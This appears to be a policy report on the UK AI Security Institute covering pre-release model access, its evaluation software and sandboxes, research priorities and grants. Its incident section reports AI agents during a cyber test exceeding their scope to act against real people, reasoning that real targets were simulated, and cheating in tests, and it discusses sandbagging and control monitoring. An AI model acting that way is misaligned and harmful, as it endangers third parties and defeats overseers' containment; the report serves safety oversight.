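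At first this looked like the company's own choice. The Financial Times had reported that Anthropic declined to submit the model despite giving similar American organisations access (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The outside testers included METR, one of the Taskforce's first partners. In the Commons, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Prime Minister Burnham about the report, and Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security" (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

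On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cybersecurity. Politico's sources were a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day.

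The US official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the official as adding, "Because they're American companies and this has been our policy". The official claimed the policy applied to every new frontier model, but the Institute had received Mythos and Fable before their release earlier in the year. Either US agencies had reviewed those models first, or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

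Anthropic appears to have complied. When it launched Mythos 5.1, it said that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to include international partners. What OpenAI did is less clear, and it declined to comment. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the Institute would not get the models launched on 22 September, but neither company had confirmed this.

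The White House then reversed its position. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the Institute early access without facing repercussions from the administration. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) called this a softer stance on international safety work. Two days earlier, Trump's AI task force had told developers to report security incidents involving their models.

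The real gap was longer than the often-quoted 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Mythos 5.1 had launched 40 days before the reversal, and pre-release testing would have had to start even earlier. The Telegraph reported only that companies were free to share models again, not that the Institute had received one.

The immediate damage was probably modest, because the Institute could still test Fable 5.1 and other public models as a customer. But it lost the chance to find faults before launch and to examine Mythos 5.1 with looser safeguards. More seriously, access turned out to depend on a foreign government as well as on the companies, and the UK's agreements with the companies could not change that.

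### Ways to make access more secure

The UK could continue to rely on companies' goodwill. A willing company can supply things that are hard to write into a law, such as an engineer who explains why a test failed. This approach also avoids delaying the launch of new products in the UK. But in 2024 one critic told PoliticsHome that a law would take a year or more to pass, and that the government should not be "waiting for companies to stop cooperating" before it acted. The critic was right about timing, since the UK could not have passed a law during the interruption in the autumn of 2026.

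The most obvious alternative is a legal duty to share models. Ministers have moved away from this idea and then partly back. In March 2025 the minister Feryal Clark said the government was still "clear in its ambition" to legislate on the most powerful systems, as Parallel Parliament records. Asked that July whether the Institute would get statutory powers, she replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). That left the question unanswered, because a regulator of banks or hospitals can control how its industry uses a model but cannot see the model before release.

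In a Commons debate in December 2025, an MP called the lack of an AI Bill "profoundly disappointing" and asked for a stronger statutory remit for the Institute (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025). As of 8 October 2026, ministers had still not agreed how far new rules should go (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026). Four days later, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but argued that no country could deal with AI's challenges alone (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026).

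Supporters of a duty can point to the governing Labour Party's 2024 manifesto, which pledged binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Ritchie quotes the pledge in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* and argues that the case for regulation was largely hypothetical then, but stopped being so once Mythos had found thousands of new security vulnerabilities. Supporters can also cite the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, although this power is mainly useful for models already on the European market.

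A British legal duty to share models before release would have helped only partly in autumn 2026. Parliament could most easily have applied it to models sold in the UK, but that would have excluded Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering to British organisations. The duty could have covered Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, but their developers would then have had to disobey the White House, break British law or keep the products out of the UK. The threat of lost sales might have persuaded them to lobby Washington for an exception. They might equally have left British customers waiting, as the Business Secretary feared when he rejected compulsory testing. A duty would work better against a company that was free to cooperate but didn't want to. It should specify which version must be shared, how far ahead and how long testing lasts, because a company could otherwise comply by sharing a model the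 evening before launch.

The government is a large customer, so it could also make pre-release testing a condition of contracts for public services. This would not need an Act, and a court could enforce the contract. But it would bind only companies that want British public contracts, and any contract would probably excuse a company whose own government had forbidden it to share its models. Officials who had already chosen a supplier might also be reluctant to hear that its next model was dangerous.

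An exchange with allied governments would most directly address what went wrong in 2026. The American testing body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and has renegotiated its older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The UK could ask for CAISI's results, or for the Institute to receive each model after an agreed number of days. The UK's bargaining strength is the quality of its testers, which CAISI knows from the joint tests of 2024.

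A written arrangement with Washington would make the UK even more dependent on American politics. CAISI's position is uncertain, since Gizmodo reported that a White House order gave similar work to a new group and left it unclear whether CAISI could still share its findings with the public. The administration also withdrew its request after 17 days and could make it again. Still, a written arrangement would at least have given British officials something to invoke in September.

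Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the Institute should do more work that does not need privileged access, such as helping British testing firms and developing ways to verify what AI agents have done. This would make another interruption less damaging, but it would not replace early testing, because only someone with access to the model can warn the public before release.

The best course is probably to start by negotiating with Washington, while preparing a narrow legal duty. An agreement with the US would protect the Institute if the White House intervened again, and the duty would do so if a company refused to cooperate. Until either is in place, the Institute could ask each developer to tell it promptly when another government has asked for a model to be withheld, so that ministers do not find out from the press.

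## Building the software, computing and secure test environment

Besides access to a model, a testing team needs computers, software and a sealed-off environment where the model can act without affecting anything real. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) said that every team attempting serious evaluation builds most of this from scratch and rarely documents it. AISI spent two years building its own. Its software became widely used, but in July 2026 its test environment failed to stop AI agents from acting against real people.

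### Computing

The computing a team needs depends on its access to models. When the Institute tests a closed model such as Claude, the model normally runs on the developer's computers. The Institute then needs only ordinary cloud computers to send the questions, record the answers and host the practice networks that agents attack. If a model's weights are public, the Institute can run the model itself, but the largest models need many specialised chips (GPUs) working together. Research on a model's internals also needs GPUs.

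The Taskforce got its first computing power with help from No10 Data Science. This was a sensible start, because the Downing Street team already knew how to get such systems running inside government. But the Taskforce wanted to run larger experiments. In October 2023 it described a "compute divide" between researchers in industry and those in universities and the public sector. Its example was large-scale interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings to learn how it produces its answers.

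The Taskforce helped DSIT and the University of Bristol launch Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with thousands of GPUs. The machine was still being planned when the Taskforce announced it, so it was not available for the Bletchley demonstrations a few days later.

Isambard-AI is also a shared machine. It and Dawn, a supercomputer in Cambridge, formed the first stage of the AI Research Resource, a £250 million programme for universities, companies and public bodies, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026). In 2025 the government pledged over £1 billion more to make the resource 20 times larger by 2030. These sums, and the £1.5 billion for computing that the AI Security Institute mentioned in its May 2024 progress report, are national totals, not the Institute's own computing budget.

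The Institute seems to use two kinds of computing. Its everyday research platform runs at least partly in the cloud, since its engineers used AI models in July 2026 to search the platform for cloud security mistakes. For the largest models with public weights, it has computing that it described in an announcement as "supercomputer-scale". This probably comes from Isambard-AI, but the Institute did not name the machine there or say how much time it gets. A new team can begin with cloud computers and companies' models, and needs a supercomputer only when it starts to host large models or study their internals.

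Running the models is also becoming a larger part of the work because tests now need higher token limits. A team that budgets only for hardware will probably underestimate the cost of running them. In 2026 UK AISI released optstop, a tool that keeps a test running where the result is uncertain and stops it where the estimate is precise enough.

### How Inspect runs a test

Inspect is a software library, meaning a collection of ready-made code that researchers use in their own short programs. A basic test in Inspect has a dataset, a solver and a scorer. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can do simple laboratory arithmetic:

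1. **The dataset** holds four questions with their correct answers. One asks how much salt goes into 250 millilitres of a solution that needs 9 grams per litre. The answer is 2.25 grams.
2. **The solver** puts each question to the model, with an instruction to end the reply with a number. The researcher asks for five attempts at each question, which gives 20 replies.
3. **The scorer** takes the last number in each reply and compares it with the correct answer.

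The model gets five, five, three and one right on the four questions, so it scores 14 out of 20, or 70%. The researcher then opens the log, where Inspect has recorded every message. Four of the replies about salt ended with "two and a quarter grams", which the scorer marked wrong because it was looking for digits. The model's real score is 18 out of 20, or 90%. The researcher can correct the scorer and mark the stored replies again without rerunning the model.

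Researchers can change one part of a test and keep the others. To compare two models, they run the same test and change only the model's name. To test an agent, they replace the simple solver with one that lets the model use tools over many steps. For long written answers, they can use another language model as the scorer. Changing one part at a time makes it easier to tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models or from the test setup.

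### Why the Institute gave Inspect away

The Institute released Inspect under an open-source licence in spring 2024, so anyone can use, read and change the code. The Institute dated the announcement to 21 April, but in later accounts it gave the date as May.

From the start, the government expected the Institute's research to supply "technical tools for governance and regulation", according to the 2023 founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. Hogarth argued for open source on the grounds that AI safety needs coordination between countries and institutions, and that shared software can help to provide it. Say's *AI Safety Institute launches evaluations platform* reported that the Institute also wanted a more consistent approach to safety testing.

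Other testers adopted Inspect. Apollo Research tried it for three months and then dropped its own software, because Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves". METR built its cloud testing platform on Inspect. According to AISI, by June 2026 more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect's main code, and other governments were using it. AISI therefore gets improvements and bug reports from people it does not employ, and it can hire researchers who already know its software.

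Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, called the Institute's tools the most widely used of any that a government has backed. This is plausible, but there are few such tools to compare them with. Apollo's decision is more convincing evidence, because a specialist team gave up a working alternative.

The Institute gave up little secrecy by making the software freely available, because it could publish the framework and keep its most sensitive questions private. A bigger risk is that many testers now depend on the same code, so a fault in it could distort results in several countries at once. The Institute also depends on a few people outside government. JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, founded Meridian Labs, which has since supported the Institute's work on other tools. A government that copies this approach should make sure its own engineers can maintain the code if an outside partner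 leaves.

### The tools that followed

| Date | Release | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Inspect Evals | Ready-made tests that run in Inspect |
| August 2025 | Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit | Isolated environments for testing agents |
| October 2025 | ControlArena | Experiments on keeping AI agents under control |
| June 2026 | Engineering Playbook | A guide to building a whole evaluation platform |
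| October 2026 | Transect | Making sense of the records of long agent runs |

Inspect Evals started with dozens of tests and had over 200 by June 2026, covering coding, reasoning, general knowledge and other subjects. It saves researchers from rewriting a published test and perhaps introducing mistakes. Because the tests are public, they work well for a new team checking its equipment, but they are a poor basis for telling a minister that a model is safe.

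The Engineering Playbook covers the less visible work around the tests. The Institute divides it into five layers:

- **Evaluate** is the testing framework, mainly Inspect.
- **Isolate** is the set of environments that contain a model during a test.
- **Connect** sits between researchers and the companies' models, and lets the Institute audit each request and control its cost.
- **Run** is the platform where researchers work, with their machines, data and computing.
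- **Scale** is the large computing needed to host the biggest models with public weights.

Only the first layer is about designing and scoring tests, and even that is largely software work. If a government hires mainly research scientists, they will therefore end up doing engineering, probably slowly. The AI specialists who are hardest to recruit need colleagues who know cloud systems, networks and security, some of whom may be easier to find.

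Transect helps evaluators review long test records. An agent may now work for so long, and delegate so much to other agents, that the record of one test fills hundreds of pages. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) warn in *Transect* that evaluators can reliably infer fewer things about an agent's behaviour than before. Their software uses language models to label the stages of a run and puts the labels on a timeline, next to the agents' recorded actions and token use. A reviewer can click on a label to see the passage it is based on.

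They tried Transect on a test of AI research skills in which the agents used almost 13 million tokens. The timeline showed that the agents spent most of their effort running things and writing up a paper, and did little sustained work on forming hypotheses. A final score would not have shown this. But the labels can be wrong, and a reviewer could adjust the labelling until it matched the story they expected. Transect lets a team save its settings and reuse them for similar tests, which makes such adjustments easier to spot.

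### Keeping agents inside the test

A *sandbox* is an isolated computer environment in which a program can run without affecting anything outside. Evaluators need one because an agent writes and runs its own code, and nobody can know beforehand what that code will do. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect stays outside the sandbox. When the model issues a command, Inspect sends it into the sandbox and receives the result. Inspect can therefore keep a record that the agent should not be able to alter, although the Institute acknowledged that a future agent might try to attack Inspect from inside the sandbox.

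The toolkit supports three ways to build a sandbox. Docker Compose sets up containers, which are light and quick to start but share the core of the host computer's operating system. Kubernetes manages larger groups of containers. Proxmox provides virtual machines for high-risk tests. These are complete simulated computers and are harder to break out of than containers. The Institute uses all three, and has helped METR, Apollo Research and its American counterpart CAISI adopt them.

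A senior manager and a technical lead decide how much isolation each test needs. They consider three things separately:

- **Tooling:** which tools the model can use, and whether it can run code.
- **Host:** how well the sandbox protects the computer it runs on.
- **Network:** which outside systems the model can reach, including the internet.

Strong protection in one of these areas does not make up for weak protection in another. An agent in a well-built virtual machine with open internet access may be unable to damage the tester's computers but can still reach other computers on the internet.

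The Institute was already worried about its sandboxes in early 2026. In March it published a test of whether agents could break out of containers. In April it reported that it had put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the engineers' precautions, the agent identified the Institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the Institute's research.

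The experiments were useful, and few organisations would have published the second. But they mainly examined whether an agent could escape or learn too much about its surroundings, whereas the failure that summer involved an agent's use of access the Institute had given it.

### The incident of July 2026

On the morning of 28 July 2026 the Institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers from one of its test systems. Within minutes the team running the test began checking the agents' activity, and it found that some had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the test as a routine cyber evaluation in which seven models worked on a challenge in two simulated networks.

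| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 17 actions came from one line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they are not independent. They don't show how often the model would do this elsewhere. Still, the model crossed the limits of the test in about a fifth of its runs, which is too often to dismiss as a fluke.

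The Institute found no evidence of real-world harm, though some actions had a limited effect outside the test. The most serious attempts failed, partly because members of the public were careful. The Institute admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

The agents reached real systems through the internet access that the Institute had left on, partly so they could download tools. No agent broke out of its sandbox. OpenAI's model, like Anthropic's, was running without its cyber safeguards.

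Within about an hour of the alert, staff had ended the runs and isolated the machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models. The Institute published its findings on 4 August, a week after the discovery, and contacted the people and organisations affected. It said it would work with METR on an independent review.

But the unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July, so some of it went unnoticed for up to three days. This delay matters more than the fast response in judging the test environment, because an agent can do a lot in that time.

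### What the Institute concluded about its own oversight

AISI admitted that it had not built a system to monitor this kind of test as it ran. Such a system could have flagged or blocked the activity sooner than the general security monitoring that raised the alert.

The Institute had also considered open internet access an acceptable risk in cyber tests of earlier models, and it did not review that decision quickly enough as the models improved. All its other evaluations already had detailed network controls, so the tests designed to bring out hacking skills had the loosest limits on agents' network access.

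In some runs, faulty instructions also implied that the agent could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. This probably contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because agents also exceeded their scope in some runs with correct instructions. The Institute had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet, which was one of five possible factors in the technical report, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. Until then, it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

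Better instructions would help, but a later investigation suggests they would not be enough. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in a simulation. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often went ahead in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Tests of models from other companies produced similar results.

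Testers therefore can't rely on a model to detect where a test ends, and its written reasoning may falsely reassure a monitor. AISI (2026) rightly concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

Other evaluators had similar failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told it had no internet access, but the partner had connected it through a configuration mistake. The Institute had allowed internet access on purpose, but in both cases the agents' activity reached real systems before anyone stopped it.

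Anthropic's experience also shows that old incidents are hard to find. Its first search covered about 141,000 records and found three cases. The search missed a set of records that also involved internet access, and a fourth case, from January 2026, was not discovered until August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious. The Institute is auditing its own past tests and should assume that a first search will miss something.

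### The changes announced on 1 October

After the incident the Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, about two months later, it announced that it had completed the first phase of its security work and could resume most evaluations. The National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that helps to protect the UK from cyber-attacks, had supported the work. In AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the Institute reported that it had made the three changes it promised in August:

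- **Internet access.** The Institute had promised detailed network controls for its cyber tests. Staff now have to justify internet access for a test, where previously they could allow it by default.
- **Live monitoring.** The Institute had promised a system that watches a test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside its scope.
- **Test design.** Designers have to assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and limit in advance what it could do. They also have to check that the model can solve the task in the intended way.

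These changes address the causes well. Live monitoring is probably the most valuable, because it can also catch mistakes in the network controls. The Institute described the work as unfinished, and the evidence that the new system works comes mainly from the Institute itself. METR could provide better evidence by running an agent that deliberately breaks the rules and timing how long the monitoring takes to stop it.

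The Institute's later tests suggest that the need for secure test environments will grow. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted similar unauthorised activity in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. The Australian government has since published its own guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*.

### Speed against containment

Tight containment slows a team down because engineers have to build the controls and managers have to approve exceptions. An agent that can't download a common tool may also fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. Open internet access is the easier choice when a company's launch date is approaching.

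The Institute's pause shows that loose containment can cause longer delays. The pause lasted through September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI launched several new models. The White House was keeping some of those models from the Institute at the time, but even if the Institute had had full access, the pause would have prevented it from running its riskiest cyber tests on them before release.

A team can avoid part of this conflict by preparing before a model arrives. It can keep local copies of the software that agents usually need and build imitation websites for them to use. These are less realistic than the open internet, so a score may understate what an attacker could achieve. Stating that limit in the results is much easier than explaining to an outsider why a government test targeted them.

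The difficult part is knowing when an environment that was safe for last year's models has stopped being safe. The Institute's experience points to several signs:

- **Nobody has reviewed the permissions since a much stronger model arrived.** Each new model should trigger a review, even if the test itself has not changed.
- **Agents learn things about the testers that they should not know.** The OpenClaw experiment showed this three months before the incident.
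- **Models cheat.** The Institute's findings on cheating in its cyber tests came out a week before it discovered the incident. An agent that takes forbidden shortcuts inside a test may also take them outside it.
- **Problems come to light by accident.** If general network security or a member of the public notices first, the test team does not have adequate monitoring.
- **The records are too long for anyone to read.** Staff then see the score without knowing how the agent got it.

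One or two of these signs might justify only a closer look. By late July 2026 the Institute had seen at least the first three, and AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledged that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. A new team should give one named person outside the group running the test the authority to stop it when such signs appear, because the researchers will usually have a deadline and a good reason to continue.

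## Choosing what to research in-house and what to fund outside

### From finding dangers to looking for remedies

In February 2024 the Institute was almost entirely a testing team. Hogarth listed four areas for its tests:

- **Misuse:** whether a model makes it much easier for people to cause serious harm, particularly with chemical or biological weapons or by hacking.
- **Societal impacts:** how using AI affects individuals and society, and which tasks people use it for.
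- **Autonomous systems:** whether a model acting partly on its own could copy itself, deceive people or create more powerful AI.
- **Safeguards:** how well a developer's protections withstand attempts to get round them.

Hogarth already wanted to "look beyond evaluations". A test can show that a model is dangerous without showing how to make it safe, so a team that only runs tests has to leave all the fixes to the companies.

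In August 2024 the Institute announced plans to write outline safety cases, which it calls *sketches*, for AI systems more advanced than any that then existed. According to its blog, the sketches would focus on the risk of people losing control of such systems. Nobody can finish a safety case for a system that doesn't exist, but a sketch shows researchers what evidence is missing and therefore which problems to work on.

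One of the Institute's sketches concerns an AI company that wants to use an agent on its own computer systems. The company has to show that the agent won't leak secret data, so a red team tests whether the agent could steal data despite the company's protections. The argument then depends on three claims:

1. The red team brought out the agent's full ability to steal data.
2. The protections work at least as well in real use as they did in the test.
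3. The company was cautious when it used the test results to estimate the chance of a real leak.

The second claim is hard to support unless the test environment closely resembles a real AI company's systems. The Institute built ControlArena partly to provide such environments.

In March 2025 the Institute said it would also develop safety measures itself and pay others to do so. Its *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* explains that AI was becoming more capable faster than researchers were finding ways to make it safe. The Institute began hiring for teams on safeguards, control and alignment.

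### The research agenda of May 2025

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* sets out three considerations for choosing topics. The Institute looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, risks that the most advanced AI particularly worsens, and remedies that a government-backed research body is best placed to deliver. The last consideration is probably the most useful for a new team, because it rules out important work that a university or company would do just as well.

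| Area | What the Institute studies | Reason it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Whether AI helps people attack computer systems | Attacks could become far more frequent and sophisticated |
| Dual-use science | Scientific abilities that people could also misuse | The same skill can be beneficial or dangerous |
| Criminal misuse | Whether AI helps criminals more than the internet already does | It is unclear which crimes AI will increase most |
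| Autonomous systems | Whether models can escape human control, and whether they try to | Models may become able to cause catastrophes on their own |
| Societal resilience | How people and organisations use AI, and what large-scale problems follow | It is unclear how well UK society would cope with rapid adoption |
| Human influence | Whether AI can manipulate people or exploit emotional bonds with them | People are handing more decisions to AI |
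| Safeguards (remedy) | How to stop people from misusing or hijacking AI systems | More capable systems will attract more attackers |
| Control (remedy) | How to limit and monitor an AI system that may be trying to cause harm | Nobody can yet guarantee that an AI system's goals match human intentions |
| Alignment (remedy) | How to build AI systems that don't try to cause harm | Control is likely to become unreliable as systems grow more capable |

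The Institute kept the details of its dual-use science work out of the agenda, though it has published some of its chemistry and biology research elsewhere. The agenda also describes two teams that improve the Institute's tests. One checks whether the Institute's statistics and methods support its claims, and the other looks for ways to get the best performance out of a model.

Some of the planned work was on problems that had barely begun to appear. One was *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly in a test, which would make every other result unreliable. The Institute planned to look for three forms of it, in which a model misbehaves too rarely for a short test to catch, waits until the date shows that testing is over, or recognises that it is being tested.

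The work on crime started with a simpler method. The Institute and other government bodies wrote a set of criminal requests, such as how to embezzle from an employer without the auditors noticing. They reworded each request many times and put the versions to several models. A language model graded each reply as a refusal, an unsubstantial answer or a substantial one. This measured whether a model complied, but not whether its advice would help a criminal. The Institute acknowledged that the early tests covered only written requests and single replies, and it planned uplift studies.

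### How the Institute organised its teams

By October 2026 the AI Security Institute's job board grouped much of the research under "Risks" and "Solutions". "Risks" included vacancies in the Chem/Bio team and the Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team, while "Solutions" included vacancies in Alignment and the Red Team. Human Influence and the Core Technology Team had their own headings. The board had only eight vacancies, so it wasn't a complete list of teams. For example, it listed no vacancies in criminal misuse, but that doesn't show that the Institute had closed that work.

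The cyber and autonomous systems areas were separate in the 2025 agenda but now share a team. This makes sense because a model would probably need to hack to escape human control, and the agenda already included plans for joint tests of whether models could break into an AI company and steal a model's weights.

The Red Team seems to have taken over much of the work on safeguards and control. The Institute's blog now uses the Red Team label for studies of jailbreaks, of the systems companies use to monitor their agents, and of whether models would sabotage safety research. All of these involve attacking a protection to see if it holds. This keeps people with similar skills together, but a team that mainly attacks other people's protections may have little time to develop its own.

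The only vacancy in Alignment was for someone to lead work on the risks from AI agents and how to reduce them. It appeared a few months after Irving and several colleagues announced they were leaving for Resolution, and the work sounds more immediately practical than the theoretical research the team described in 2025.

### The renaming of February 2025

Peter Kyle, then the Secretary of State for DSIT, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" but said the UK could not enjoy AI's benefits without dealing with its risks.

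The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the changes. The Institute would have a new team on criminal misuse, working with the Home Office on subjects including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and more closely with the security agencies. It would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". But Kyle also said the Institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth, still its chair, said it had focused on security from the start.

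Ten days later Kyle explained the decision in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, available on the UK Parliament website. He said other DSIT programmes would deal with bias, including through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems. The Institute would keep studying dangers from AI models themselves and from people who misuse them.

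The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported criticism from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI and data on society. In a fuller version of his statement carried by LBC, he said the government risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed" after promising that its AI institute would tackle them. He also pointed to past scandals over biased systems in countries including Australia and the Netherlands.

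The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned that narrowing the focus from safety to security could be dangerous. It argued that safety covers things that may be faulty, such as aircraft, while security usually implies an attacker. An institute that thought only about attackers could neglect an AI system that causes a disaster by itself. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* described the partnership with the defence laboratory as a move towards using frontier AI in defence, where the models' weaknesses could threaten national security.

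The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, thought the Institute was already too narrow and too focused on risk. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), Ayesha Bhatti, the Center's head of UK and EU policy, called for an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using AI. The same body would then have both promoted AI and tested its dangers.

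### What the Institute studied after the change

The Institute stopped working on bias, apparently before it was renamed. The Taskforce tested chatbots for bias in 2023, and its career-advice demonstration at Bletchley was a study of bias by any ordinary definition, so Hogarth's claim about the focus "from the start" is too strong. But none of the Institute's blog posts from the year between those results and the renaming was about bias, and none has been since. Ministers were probably confirming a choice the Institute had largely made.

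The Institute did not abandon social harms, which had been the wider fear. The agenda it published three months later included human influence and a new programme on societal resilience, with plans to study over-reliance on AI and threats to jobs. The Institute has since published work on whether chatbots mislead voters, why they flatter users, and how much they help office workers, all topics outside national security in the usual sense.

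Research on loss of control also expanded to include new work on control and alignment, so the narrowing that the Center for AI Policy feared didn't happen. The crime team broadened the Institute's work, and the Institute later published research on fraud and an approach to preventing AI-generated abuse images. AI Now's concern has more support, because in 2026 the Institute worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders could use advanced AI, though that is quite different from using it in weapons.

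Kyle's claim that the work wouldn't change was closer to the truth than the claim that the Institute had abandoned wider harms, but it wasn't quite accurate. In December 2025 Beaumont, then the director, described the year as a shift to "a clearer, more focused remit".

Birtwistle was right about one narrower problem, the lack of government testing for discrimination in unreleased models. The programmes Kyle named support work on fairness across the economy, but nothing in the letter suggests that they test frontier models before release. The Institute has access to unreleased models and could repeat something like the career-advice test with few resources. If it doesn't, probably no other part of government will check these models for discrimination before release.

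The Institute's own criteria provide a better defence than the one ministers gave. Discrimination doesn't require advanced AI. The best-known scandals in Australia (over welfare debts) and the Netherlands (over childcare benefits) involved much simpler systems, which a small team of frontier specialists could reasonably leave to others. When a government narrows a team's remit, it should announce at the same time which criterion each dropped topic failed and who will take it over.

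### Grants for research on AI in society

The Taskforce began paying outside organisations in 2023, mostly to help with its own tests. The Institute also awards grants, choosing among projects that researchers propose.

The first scheme was for *systemic AI safety*, the study of what happens when AI becomes part of hospitals, banks and other institutions. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* explains that the Institute's work had so far focused on models, while the risks also depend on the systems around them. For example, the Institute's staff could test whether a model can attack a power network, but they need people who understand power networks to find out how well the network would withstand an attack.

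The government announced the scheme at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and opened applications that October. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* put the first phase at £4 million, out of £8.5 million for the whole scheme. The AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* lists building a wider research community as one of the scheme's aims.

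The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* describes how it chose the projects:

1. Universities, businesses and non-profits submitted more than 300 applications.
2. Over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82.
3. An expert panel, chaired by the chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group, judged merit and likely impact.
4. The Institute made the final choice of 20 projects, each worth up to £200,000.

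Two public funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, ran the assessment, so the Institute didn't have to build a grants office. The Institute announced the awards in April 2025, less than six months after applications opened.

The projects covered many of the harms that critics had accused the Institute of dropping two months earlier. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute would study how AI-generated disinformation could stir up disorder after a security incident. Others would look at AI risk training for trade union members, and at how to stop AI from using a photograph to work out someone's location. But the Institute had designed the programme before it was renamed, so the awards show that it kept its existing commitments, not that it would have chosen the same themes afterwards.

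In March 2025 the Institute opened a Challenge Fund, its first grant scheme under its new name. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* put more emphasis on protecting critical industries, preventing misuse and keeping control of AI systems. Academics and non-profits anywhere in the world could apply for grants of £50,000 to £200,000.

The grant terms were awkward for small organisations. According to the AI Security Institute's *Advancing AI safety and security through grant funding and collaborations*, an applicant could wait 12 weeks for a reply to the first form, spend up to six weeks improving the proposal with an Institute researcher, and then wait another 12 weeks for a decision. Companies can release a new generation of models in that time, which is about seven months. The Institute normally paid only after a project finished, but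 it would consider earlier instalments. A non-profit with four staff may not be able to cover salaries until then, although a university usually can.

### The Alignment Project

The Institute's largest grant programme is the Alignment Project, which funds research on alignment and control. It began in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the launch came a week after the White House called for similar funding.

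By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million. The partners included the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, the British public funders UKRI and ARIA, and philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences. Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI also took part. Applicants could ask for £50,000 to £1 million. Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025) reported that up to £5 million of computing was also available.

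The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* records more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The Institute scored each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, likely use and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. Its staff helped these applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won funding. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average grant was about £450,000.

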